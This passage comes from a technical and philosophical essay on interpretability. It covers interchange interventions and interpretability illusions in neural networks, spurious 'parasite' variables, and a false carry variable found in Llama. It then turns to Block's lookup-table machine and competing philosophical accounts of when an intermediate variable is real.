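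The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore little evidence of what the layer does. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such an MLP receives the signal even if it doesn't use it, and its output weights can usually write along the direction that the later components read.

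Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a patch could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. This may explain a finding by Hase and colleagues about ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP. They had found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with an intervention along a single direction, which had almost no effect once they removed the disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route to the output, without changing a stored fact.

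### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Earlier layers can produce variation in directions that don't affect the next layer's output, so a faithful variable can have a component in those directions.

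Wu and colleagues use the third unit of the small network as their example. The output weights, (0, 2, 1), read only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of the unit's direction, and the rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), doesn't affect the output. Patching the third unit from the source 5 into the base 1 gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the readable part gives 1.8, a fifth of the effect, so the test would reject the unit that produces the output.

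This calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and rescaling the readable part to that length gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The diagonal also passes, because its readable part points along (0, 2, 1) as well, the only direction that the output weights read. The test therefore cannot distinguish the third unit from the diagonal in this network, which supports the reply's general point, although the figure of 1.8 does not.

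Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in such a small network. We can re-describe its hidden layer using the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −2). The first carries the input, the second is always 0, and the output ignores the third. The diagonal is now the working direction, and the original third unit is a mixture of a dormant direction and a disconnected one. They argue that a similar re-description of a real transformer would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, although these seem to have different functions.

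The diagonal patch can also be seen as exposing two effects that normally cancel. In the two-unit example, let p be the sum of the units and q the first minus the second. Both carry the information, and the later layers read (p − q)/2, which is 0 on every ordinary run because p and q are equal. The diagonal patch changes only p. The equality circuit also contains real effects that cancel, those of B1 and B2, but they do so only for some pairs of inputs. Because p and q cancel on every input, the network's normal behavior doesn't depend on either. Makelov and colleagues also think it unlikely that many strong signals in a network cancel almost exactly.

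The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since the model gets 91.6 per cent of the original sentences right. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with this effect would be enough to reverse an answer. Wu and colleagues' own search gave similar figures, with an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. Both groups conclude that this MLP contributes little, but they disagree about whether DAS had suggested otherwise.

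The reply's criticism of the factual experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction matches an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and it might not work for any other fact.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a wider class of spurious variables that need not involve directions the network ignores. A discriminative direction in a layer separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that lack it. A steering direction in the same layer changes the output predictably when an activation moves far enough along it. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction, although the network processes the two independently. The network may use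 both directions on ordinary inputs, but for unrelated purposes.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this. When such a map patches one coordinate, it reads along one direction, r, and writes along another, w:

h* = h(b) + [r · (h(s) − h(b))] w.

For a rotation, r and w are the same. A general linear map only requires r · w = 1, so it can also amplify the difference it reads. If the discriminative direction d and the steering direction e are perpendicular, the map can use r = d and w = d + λe. The patch then copies the source's coordinate along d and changes the coordinate along e by λ times the difference along d.

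λ has to be large enough that a patch changes the output when the base and source differ in the feature, but small enough that it doesn't when they match. Suppose that inputs with the feature have activations between 0.95 and 1.05 along d, and the others between −1.05 and −0.95. Suppose also that ordinary activations lie between −1 and 1 along e, and that the output changes when the activation along e goes above 2 or below −2. With λ = 2, a patch between the groups moves the activation by at least 3.8 along e, which is enough to cross a threshold from any starting point in the ordinary range. A patch within a group moves it by at most 0.2, which is too little to reach either threshold.

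In general, a suitable λ exists if

g/s > (m + t)/(2D).

Along e, t is the threshold, m is the largest size of an ordinary coordinate, and g is the smallest distance from an ordinary activation to a threshold. Along d, D is the distance by which both groups clear zero, and s is the spread within a group. In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is about 1.6. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, but they can't be parallel. For the algorithm to match on every pair, the network must also give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes.

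Rotations need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify a difference. The discriminative direction must separate the groups widely enough to cover the whole distance, which requires D > m + t, and the variation within each group must be small.

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations in their experiments. Each map rotated the whole activation, applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and patched one of them. In the language model Pythia-1b, they tried to make the gender of a subject control the number of the verb. The model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They trained the map so that patching gender from the second sentence into the first would favour "are". The patch had this effect on new sentences too, and the effect was stronger than with a rotation alone.

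The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5B, where the best map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold and the best rotation about 8-fold. In GPT-2 medium, however, a rotation did as well as the more flexible map, raising the odds about 13-fold.

An algorithm in which gender determines verb number is implausible, and it fails even without a patch, because the model gives a singular verb after both subjects. The experiment shows how easily a patch can make one feature control another, but the false algorithm did not pass a complete test of causal abstraction.

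### A carry variable for addition

The second experiment is closer to normal research practice, because researchers had good reason to look for the variable. A model that adds two-digit numbers might compute whether the last digits sum to more than 9 and, if so, carry 1 to the tens. The base input, 27 + 64, has a carry of 1 and an answer of 91. The source input, 18 + 11, has a carry of 0, so patching its carry into the base should change the answer to 81.

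Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 per cent of such sums right, but tests using rotations had not found a carry variable in it. Tests using Sutter and colleagues' maps appeared to find one. In layer 20, the patch produced the predicted answer in at least 96.6 per cent of tests on new sums.

They then trained maps to use the same difference between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by an amount other than 10. If the amount was 3, the patch above should give 88 instead of 81. The maps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible addition algorithm uses the carry to add 3, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this signal to add 10.

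To see how the maps worked, they also took a random test prompt for each point in the plane of the two transformed coordinates, moved its activation to that point and plotted how the output changed. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carry, the two groups of sums lay apart in a middle region where the answer did not change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay on either side of it, along the perpendicular diagonal. The plot for gender and verb number had the same layout, so in both cases the inputs differed along one direction and the output changed along another.

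Finally, the researchers removed the plane from the model's activations in that layer. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. The model can therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. The researchers note that the small loss does not prove that the model wasn't using the plane, because self-repair might have hidden its role.

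The case against this carry variable is strong mainly because the three results agree. Llama might still represent a carry variable non-linearly. The definition is also weak because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They offer conditions that should usually be sufficient, such as the features being unrelated in the training data. It is easy to accept that gender and verb number are causally independent, but whether a carry and a change of 10 are independent is what the experiment set out to test, so the controls are especially important.

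### Activations that the network never produces

The diagonal patch gave the second unit a value that it never has without intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that many interventions create such unusual states, including patches of ordinary neurons. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Patching always stays within the set of normal activations only if every combination of the coordinates' usual values also occurs normally. A convex region meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

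Grant and colleagues found such departures in practice for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from ordinary ones than separate samples of ordinary activations were from each other.

Whether an unusual activation does harm depends on the claim that the experiment is supposed to support. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when a second coordinate is low and 3 when the second is high, and later layers use only the sign of the first. Patching a 1 into a run where the second coordinate is high creates a combination that never otherwise occurs, but the output doesn't change because the sign is the same. The patch would still mislead a researcher studying how the next layer handles the exact value.

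Harm is more likely when the patch switches on a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, that feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. Each class contains two activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B activation should change the answer to A.

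| Activation | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both shifts succeed, but the first works only through u₃, which is 0 on every ordinary input, so its success gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

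As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving each altered activation to the nearest point between real A activations. In this example, the effect then disappears, which they take to confirm that it was spurious. But both shifted activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the only point between the two A activations that the network does not classify as A. The check therefore also rejects the second shift, which works through an ordinary unit. Looking at which units have switched on gives a clearer answer here.

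A patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and an extra signal from the context to the network. On ordinary runs, this signal has to exceed 1.25 before the network answers C. After the first shift, it only has to exceed 0.75, because u₃ also contributes to C. If every test uses a signal below 0.75, the patch will seem only to change the answer from B to A.

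One remedy is to train the alignment map to keep patched activations close to normal ones. For each patch, Grant and colleagues average real activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce, and penalise the patched activation's distance from this average. When they repeated the price comparison experiment on Alpaca with a small penalty, the patched activations were closer to normal and IIA did not fall. In an artificial task with ten classes, smaller departures from normal were associated with better results on classes left out of the map's training. They warn, however, that a small departure can still switch on a hidden pathway.

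### Checks on a successful patch

Makelov and colleagues recommend testing more than the final output. They also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything at a token position has to pass through it. The false carry variable lay in the residual stream and worked on new sums, so a researcher needs several checks.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What can still go wrong |
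|---|---|---|
| Train on many pairs and test on new ones | A direction that fits only the training examples | Spurious directions can also work on new inputs |
| Patch the whole component | An effect that the rest of the component normally cancels | Real variables sometimes cancel too |
| Remove the part that later weights ignore | An effect that depends on a disconnected direction | Parasite features need not use one |
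| Search in the residual stream | A signal that normally bypasses the patched component | A map can still join unrelated directions there |
| Train the same kind of map to produce arbitrary effects | A map that can link the signal to almost any output | If the arbitrary effects succeed, the real variable may still exist |
| Plot the output across the patched plane | Inputs that differ along one direction while the output changes along another | The plot covers only the plane that the map chose |
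| Remove the variable and compare with random removals | A variable that the network does not need | Self-repair can hide the loss of a real variable |
| Compare patched activations with normal ones, and look for newly active units | An effect that depends on states the network never reaches | The patch may produce a state that is normal for other inputs |
| Repeat the patch in other contexts | Side effects in the contexts tested | Nobody can test every context |

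## Applying the tests to a lookup table

The hierarchical equality task is small enough to try these methods on a lookup table, which no behavioural test could rule out. The derivations below are illustrative and do not come from published experiments. The table has sixteen rows, one for each combination of A1 to A4, and each row stores the right answer. The machine copies the four digits into an address, finds the row with that address and outputs the answer stored there.

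An experimenter looking for B1, the variable for "A1 equals A2", might start by patching single digits of the address. Copying A1 from a source run flips the answer whenever the two runs differ in A1. M, the original equality circuit, predicts a flip whenever they differ in B1. The observed and predicted results match only if A2 is the same in both runs, so IIA is 50 per cent and no single digit carries B1.

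Patching the first two digits of the address together gives an IIA of 100 per cent. But this only changes the input, as with the copying layer discussed earlier, and the rival pairings pass in the same way. It seems reasonable to require that B1 be stored separately from the raw digits.

### Relabelling the address

A one-to-one relabelling can provide that place. The new address is (B1, A2, B2, A4), where B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4 and 0 otherwise. The relabelling loses no information, because A1 equals A2 if B1 is 1 and is the opposite digit if B1 is 0, and B2 and A4 determine A3 in the same way.

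The new address is (1, 1, 1, 1) on the base input 1111 and (0, 0, 1, 1) on the source input 1011. Swapping in the source's B1 gives (0, 1, 1, 1), which converts back to row 0111. That row stores 0, which is M's output when B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. For every pair of inputs, the swap makes the machine look up a row with the source's B1 and the base's B2, and every such row stores the answer that M computes from those two values. The same is true of B2 when it is swapped instead, so the table passes all the tests for both variables.

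The rival pairings need only a different relabelling. For the algorithm that pairs A1 with A3, the new address could be ("A1 equals A3", A3, "A2 equals A4", A4). "A1 equals A3" is 1 in both the same base and source, so swapping it leaves the answer at 1, as that algorithm predicts.

Even a letter-counting variable, like the one in the earlier control task, passes. Read each address as a number from 0 to 15, and let V record whether its English name has an even number of letters, as "zero" and "eleven" do. As in the control task, the algorithm is right exactly when V has its true value. Eight of the sixteen names have an even number of letters. Four of those eight rows store 1 and four store 0, and the other eight rows split the same way. We can pair each row in the first group with a row in the second that stores the opposite answer, then relabel every row by its value of V and the number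 of its pair. Changing V then moves the machine to the other row of the pair and flips the answer. The algorithm passes on all 256 pairs of inputs, although nothing in the machine counts letters.

The relabellings work even though the general theorem about unrestricted maps does not cover this table. The theorem's proof uses activations that no input produces, and each of the table's sixteen addresses belongs to an input. Zaghw and colleagues note that agreement under matching interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each variable, and in this case the location comes from the relabelling.

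### One unit for each row

Allowing only linear maps changes the result. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses the same restriction, partly because researchers can compare the size of a linear edit with the size of the shifts that ordinary interchange interventions produce.

To apply linear maps to the table, we can build it as a neural network with one hidden unit for each row. The unit for row 1011 computes

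ReLU(A1 + (1 − A2) + A3 + A4 − 3),

which is 1 if all four digits match and 0 otherwise. On any input, one unit is at 1 and the other fifteen are at 0, a pattern known as a one-hot vector. The output is a weighted sum of the units, with a cut-off t above which the answer is 1.

A linear probe can decode any yes-or-no property of the input from this layer. For B1, it sums the eight units whose rows have A1 equal to A2. It decodes "A1 equals A3" and the letter-counting variable just as well.

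Swapping is harder than reading. If h(b) and h(s) are the layer's activations on the base and the source, a linear swap produces

h* = h(b) + P(h(s) − h(b)),

where P is a fixed matrix. The output is a weighted sum of h*, so it splits into a part that depends only on the base and a part that depends only on the source:

score = f(b) + g(s).

Now take one base with B2 = 1 and one with B2 = 0, and write f₁ and f₀ for their parts of the score. Take one source with B1 = 1 and one with B1 = 0, and write g₁ and g₀ for theirs. M requires the following:

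| | Source with B1 = 1 | Source with B1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base with B2 = 1 | f₁ + g₁ > t | f₁ + g₀ ≤ t |
| Base with B2 = 0 | f₀ + g₁ ≤ t | f₀ + g₀ > t |

Adding the top left and bottom right entries gives f₁ + f₀ + g₁ + g₀ > 2t. Adding the other two gives f₁ + f₀ + g₁ + g₀ ≤ 2t. These cannot both be true, so no linear swap works, whatever the matrix, the output weights or the cut-off. The task requires a change in B1 to raise the score for some bases and lower it for others, but because the score is a sum, the source has the same effect on it for every base.

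At least one of the four requirements must fail for any such choice of bases and sources. The 256 pairs of inputs divide into 64 such groups of four, so IIA cannot exceed 75 per cent. A swap that does nothing would score 50 per cent. The same argument rules out both rival pairings and the letter-counting algorithm.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a failed linear search reveals a table. The contradiction depends only on the weighted sum that follows the layer, and the second layer of the hand-built equality network has such a sum after it too. No linear swap of B1 can work there, even though the network computed B1 one layer earlier. The two networks differ in what happens across all their layers:

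| Layer | Table with one unit per row | Hand-built equality network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All three pairings pass | All three pairings pass |
| First hidden layer | None passes | Only A1 with A2 and A3 with A4 passes |
| Second hidden layer | (no such layer) | None passes |

Only the equality network has a layer where one pairing passes and the alternatives fail. This is better evidence than a single high score, at least in a case small enough to test every layer and every pair. In a larger network, a linear search could still miss a variable stored non-linearly.

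### Moving Block's marker

Block's machine reads its input one remark at a time and keeps a marker on the active node of a tree. A small version can do the equality task. It starts at the root, moves down one branch for each digit, and outputs the answer stored at the node it reaches after the fourth digit. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 nodes.

An experimenter can patch this machine by moving the marker. Suppose the base is 1111 and the source is 1011. After two digits, the marker is at node 11 in the base run and at node 10 in the source run. The experimenter moves the base run's marker from 11 to 10 and lets the machine read the base's last two digits. The marker ends at node 1011 and the machine outputs 0, as M predicts for a swap of B1. The output matches M's prediction for all 256 pairs of base and source, with no relabelling.

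B2 fails because the marker reflects both A3 and A4 only after the fourth digit, when it also reflects A1 and A2. Moving the marker at that point imports the source's final answer, which matches M's prediction for B2 only half the time. The marker reflects every digit read so far at every stage. B1 passed because after the second digit, and at no other stage, B1 is the only part of that history that affects the rest of the run.

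In a conversation, much more of the history affects later replies. Suppose that in the base run the interrogator gives the name Pradeep and talks about the weather, and in the source run gives the name Fred and talks about cooking. If the machine had a variable for the name, patching it should produce a reply about the weather addressed to Fred. Moving the marker instead produces the next line of the conversation about cooking. The marker would do very well in a test that measured only mediation, because it mediates the entire effect of the past on later replies, but there is no way to patch the name without also patching the topic.

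This assumes that the marker has no useful parts, and Block's description leaves that open. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the nodes are abstract, so many physical arrangements could implement the same tree. McDermott estimates that an interrogator limited to 500 characters, mostly common words, could make about 3.3 × 10^367 different remarks at each turn. Fifty exchanges would require more than 10^18,000 nodes, but a label for the active node would fit in eight kilobytes. If the labels are arbitrary, changing some of a label's digits sends the machine to an unrelated conversation.

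The label could also be a list of everything the interrogator has typed. An experimenter could then replace "My name is Pradeep" with "My name is Fred" and leave the other remarks alone. The machine would look up a conversation about the weather with Fred, as if it had a variable for the name. But as with the copied address, the experimenter has only changed the input.

This version works only if the list leaves out the machine's own replies. In Block's original design, the machine searches for the whole conversation, including its own replies. The patched conversation might contain "My name is Fred" followed by "Hello, Pradeep", which may not appear in any of the stored sensible conversations. McDermott omits the replies because the interrogator's remarks already determine them, and omitting them also makes the patch well defined.

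The test results for Block's machine therefore depend on which variables we choose, and the story about the machine doesn't include that choice. Geiger and colleagues point out that any precise claim about what a physical device implements must begin by describing the device as a causal model.

### Compressed tables

Block considered making the machine smaller by restricting its vocabulary, letting it ramble or lose track of the conversation as people do, and combining a modest number of trees with simple conversational tricks. He thought these methods might save memory without making the machine any smarter. McDermott objected that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", since most programming techniques could count as tricks for shrinking a table.

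McDermott's example is a machine that must remember the interrogator's name. The full tree has a separate branch for every possible name, such as Pradeep or Fred, and these branches are otherwise the same. A programmer can merge them by storing the name in a memory register and inserting it wherever a reply needs it. This gives the machine an intermediate variable. Patching the register from the run with Fred into the run with Pradeep now changes the name and keeps the topic.

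The equality table shows the same thing. With 100 kinds of object instead of two digits, a full table needs 100⁴ rows, or 100 million. A programmer could replace it with a 10,000-row table that records whether the first two objects are equal, another 10,000-row table for the last two, and a four-row table that combines the results. These 20,004 rows give the same outputs as the full table, and the output of the first table is B1. The original circuit is built this way too, since each gate is equivalent to a four-row table.

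The tree gives a similar result. With three kinds of object, it has 121 nodes. Merging nodes at the same depth that lead to the same answers for every possible continuation leaves 14. Two of these come after the second object, one for "equal" and one for "different". Six come after the third, because the machine must then store both B1 and the latest object.

A table can therefore be anything from a list of whole answers to a set of small tables that feed one another, and researchers can use interventions to tell these apart even when they behave identically. It is less clear how far anyone could compress Block's machine without solving the problems of language and knowledge. McDermott doubts that registers and similar devices would make much difference to such a large tree, and nobody has produced a program that is nearly exhaustive, small enough to build and able to pass the test. So the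 compressed Blockhead that critics sometimes have in mind may have to contain many of the variables the original was meant to lack.

### From one run to a lifetime

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* that Blockhead's earlier states select its later ones but do not shape their contents. An interchange intervention is a narrower test, because it does not show whether the machine constructed its later states or retrieved them from storage. The table's stored answers existed before any input arrived, but so did the equality network's weights.

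An experimenter could get closer to their criterion by editing what a machine stores. Rewriting the reply at one node of Block's tree leaves the contents of every later node unchanged. In the sixteen-row table, changing the answer in row 1011 affects only that input. In the circuit, changing the first gate's result for the digits 1 and 0 affects all four inputs that begin with 10, because later steps use that result. Edits that spread in this way show that a system reuses its earlier results, but they still fall short of the criterion, which concerns how a thinker's beliefs develop over months and years.

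McDermott rejects the contrast, arguing that states in Block's machine play a role that differs only in detail from the role of states in an ordinary program. Any digital computer that runs for a limited time can reach only finitely many states, and a realistic model of a person would almost certainly never repeat one, so the model's possible histories also form a tree.

To support this, McDermott shows how to turn an intelligent program into a table. Suppose a program simulates a person by reading a remark, working out a reply from its store of beliefs and updating the store. The conversion takes four steps:

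1. After the instruction to read a remark, add a separate branch for each possible remark.
2. In each branch, the remark and the beliefs are now fixed, so work out the reply in advance and store it.
3. Work out the updated beliefs in advance too, and use them to expand the next turn in the same way.
4. Stop when the hour runs out, and discard the beliefs, which no longer have any use.

An automatic procedure can do all of this, so the table need not record what its authors thought. McDermott argues that there is no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, and that if the original has mental states, the table has them too.

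The procedure converts the equality circuit by creating sixteen branches, calculating B1 in each and keeping only the answer. The circuit's behaviour stays the same, but a patch on B1 works before the conversion and afterwards there is no B1 to patch. For a conversation, the beliefs disappear one turn at a time. If the programmer stops after expanding two turns, the machine has stored replies for the first two remarks and a working set of beliefs from the third onwards. The conversion therefore changes the causal structure at identifiable points. McDermott can accept this and still deny that the change matters to whether the machine has a mind, since the machine did the relevant reasoning when it was compiled.

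The argument about trees is less convincing as a reply to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. It treats each state as a single node, and at that level every program looks like a tree. A program with a register for the name differs from Block's machine in the parts that make up each state, and a diagram of the nodes doesn't show those parts.

### Passing without thinking

The equality circuit passes every test in this section, but nobody believes that its three logic gates think. Passing the tests shows that a system has particular intermediate variables and combines them in a particular way. If thought requires such variables, it presumably also requires a great many of them, related in the right ways and connected to perception and action.

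Two of Block's examples suggest that even this might not be enough. One computer controls a robot by calculating the paths of all the particles in a person's body. Another uses a description of the person's psychological mechanisms to work out what they would do next. Neither searches a list of prepared replies, and the later states of both depend in detail on earlier ones. Block thinks both are arguably unintelligent, because they calculate what a thinker would do without doing the thinking, but admits the argument is incomplete.

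Interventions would probably not distinguish the second computer from the person it simulates. To predict the person's next state, it must keep track of what they currently believe and want, and changing its record of a belief or desire should change the robot's behaviour as changing that belief or desire would change the person's. In a footnote, Block says that devices like this are unintelligent because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states. If mirroring means that matching interventions have matching effects, Block seems to be wrong that this device's causal relations fail to mirror ours. McDermott assumes that a computational model of this sort could share a person's beliefs and intentions, and leaves open whether it would have conscious experience.

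## Competing accounts of what makes an intermediate variable real

The sixteen-row table passes every test for B1 once someone relabels its address, and it passes the same tests for a variable that counts letters. Anyone who thinks B1 is real in the equality network but not in the table has to say what being real requires besides passing these tests. Some philosophers say it requires nothing more. Others require the network to represent something with the variable, to hold it in natural parts, or to rely on it when processing new inputs. Still others think the question is pointless.

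### Control

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 2003 that explaining an event means finding what made a difference to it. A good explanation tells us what would have happened if things had been different, and how someone could in principle change the result. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, apply this to algorithms:

1. A computational explanation is a causal explanation in which the causes are an algorithm's variables.
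2. If the algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, an experimenter who has the map can work out what the output would be if B1 were 0, and can change B1 without changing B2.
3. For someone who wants to explain one precisely specified behaviour, these answers leave nothing open.

From this approach, Geiger and colleagues draw a minimum requirement they call "no computation without abstraction", after Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". A network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under some one-to-one re-description. They are inclined to treat this requirement as sufficient too.

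An obvious objection is that this account counts far too many variables as real. The circuit M* counts as having B1 although nothing reads D1, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem may be good news, since its proof shows how to control a network. They compare it with proofs, which other theorists present as discoveries, that any agent with a certain behavior must have a certain kind of internal structure.

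Sutter and colleagues failed to learn some of the maps that the theorem guarantees, and Geiger and colleagues accept that this might make people reluctant to call the result a good explanation. They also suggest that M* seems different because we usually want an explanation to cover more than one well-defined behaviour. That is plausible, but it is a large concession, because it implies that control over one such behaviour is rarely enough for a good explanation.

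### Information, use and error

Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding (2023) uses this invented example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* to show that such explanations assume BERT has a state that represents a word's part of speech, and that this state is wrong in this case.

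Harding's argument starts from the premise that explanations of this kind have to cover failures as well as successes. To explain a success, a state must carry information that the network uses. To explain a failure, the state must be able to get things wrong. This gives three conditions for a set of activations to represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
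- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input in the task.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, since philosophers disagree about the details.

The first condition has a standard measure, mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

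H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the activations h. In the equality task with random digits, B1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If a probe for B1 has an expected loss of 0.1 bits, the layer must carry at least 0.9 bits of information about B1.

To test whether the network uses the information, the experimenter reduces it, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged and checks whether the network does worse. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows exactly how later layers read it. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that reduces it for every plausible way of reading it, such as every successful linear probe of minimal size. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because the same activations may also carry other properties.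 In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If erasing the number of each noun also damages BERT's analysis of the sentence structure, a worse answer does not show that BERT was using number.

A state misrepresents when it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property the input lacks. In the equality circuit, setting B1 to 0 on the input 1111 does this and makes the answer wrong. Some definitions of information would rule out such errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Mutual information allows for such errors because it measures a correlation over many inputs, and individual inputs can be exceptions.

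Yetman thinks the third condition is unnecessary, because accuracy explains neither success nor failure by itself. A driver who stays on the highways can succeed with a map of Toronto that is wrong about everything else, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. But both cases are compatible with Harding's account, which requires only that errors be possible and says that they typically, not always, harm performance.

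Yetman's more serious complaint is that Harding defines representation relative to one task, whereas having a map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets between any two points in the city. Yetman therefore asks whether a state enables robust behaviour related to a feature, whatever the task, and whether it plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Harding fixes the task in advance to avoid having to settle how a network's states could be about the outside world at all.

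More fundamentally, the three conditions don't determine which state to examine. Geiger and colleagues, Harding among them, conclude that M* meets all three. They treat the operation that sets B1 through the map as the state that represents B1, and this operation also changes the rule for D2. If we instead examine D1, which has the same value as B1 on every ordinary run, M* fails the condition of use, because erasing D1 leaves every answer unchanged. Harding's restriction to plausible readers helps when we know which activations to examine, but it doesn't determine whether an operation on two rules counts as a state.

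### Natural parts

One account of what makes an intermediate variable real limits the states that can hold it. Geiger and colleagues mention this idea as a possible response to the triviality theorem, citing Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 paper "Triviality arguments against functionalism". The account keeps Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own part of the network, because the variables are supposed to be separate causes of the output. It also requires that the network have these parts before anyone describes it in the algorithm's terms.

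Mechanistic accounts of computation develop this idea. Fuentes's *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* describes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's version, in which a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule, whatever those states are made of. A mousetrap can use a spring or a laser, but it doesn't compute, because it has to act on mice. A device that raises one number to the power of another can use any material with enough distinguishable states to stand for the numbers.

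Piccinini ties a part's function to the goals of organisms. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping regularly helps the animal survive. This lets Piccinini say that a device has miscomputed when it fails at its function, and that planets do not compute their orbits.

Fuentes adds that every step in a computational explanation must match something that happens in each system that implements it. M has a step that compares A3 with A4, but no variable in M* holds the result, so M* does not implement M. This conclusion depends on treating D2's rule as a single step. If an engineer built that rule from three equality gates, two of the gates would compute B1 and B2, and the device would contain M even though the diagram of M* does not show it.

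Critics of mechanistic accounts say that a description this abstract isn't a mechanism. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that mechanists are committed to preferring more physical detail, which would make any computational explanation an unfinished sketch. Fuentes replies that leaving out detail can improve an explanation by making it apply to more systems. A wiring diagram of neurons omits their size and shape, yet it is sometimes all an explanation needs.

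In neural networks, it is harder to say which parts are natural. If only single neurons qualify, many trained networks will have hardly any intermediate variables, because training spreads them across neurons. If any linear map is acceptable, Llama's false carry variable also qualifies, since Sutter and colleagues found it with a linear map. A defender could say that a part is natural if later layers respond to it as a unit on ordinary runs. The carry variable would probably fail this test because the map reads one direction and writes along another. But applying the test would require the same controls that exposed the carry variable as false, so the idea of a natural part does not replace them.

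### Behaviour on new inputs

Imagine a child who can do the equality task with two shapes and two faces. If the child uses M, they should also manage two shapes and two arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If they fail, Geiger and colleagues would say that B2 represents sameness only within some limited domain, if at all. This suggests another account:

1. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and most tasks have no complete list of instances.
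2. We attribute an algorithm to a system partly to predict how it will handle the rest.
3. We should therefore accept a variable only if it helps to explain how the system deals with new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues trace the last step to a 2007 paper by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. In a later summary of theories of representation, Shea describes internal entities that have usable relations to the world, such as correlations, and interact in algorithms to perform a task.

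The hand-built equality network is simple enough for us to work out how far it generalises. With D and E again as the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, the network answers "no" when

|D − E| > 0.99(D + E).

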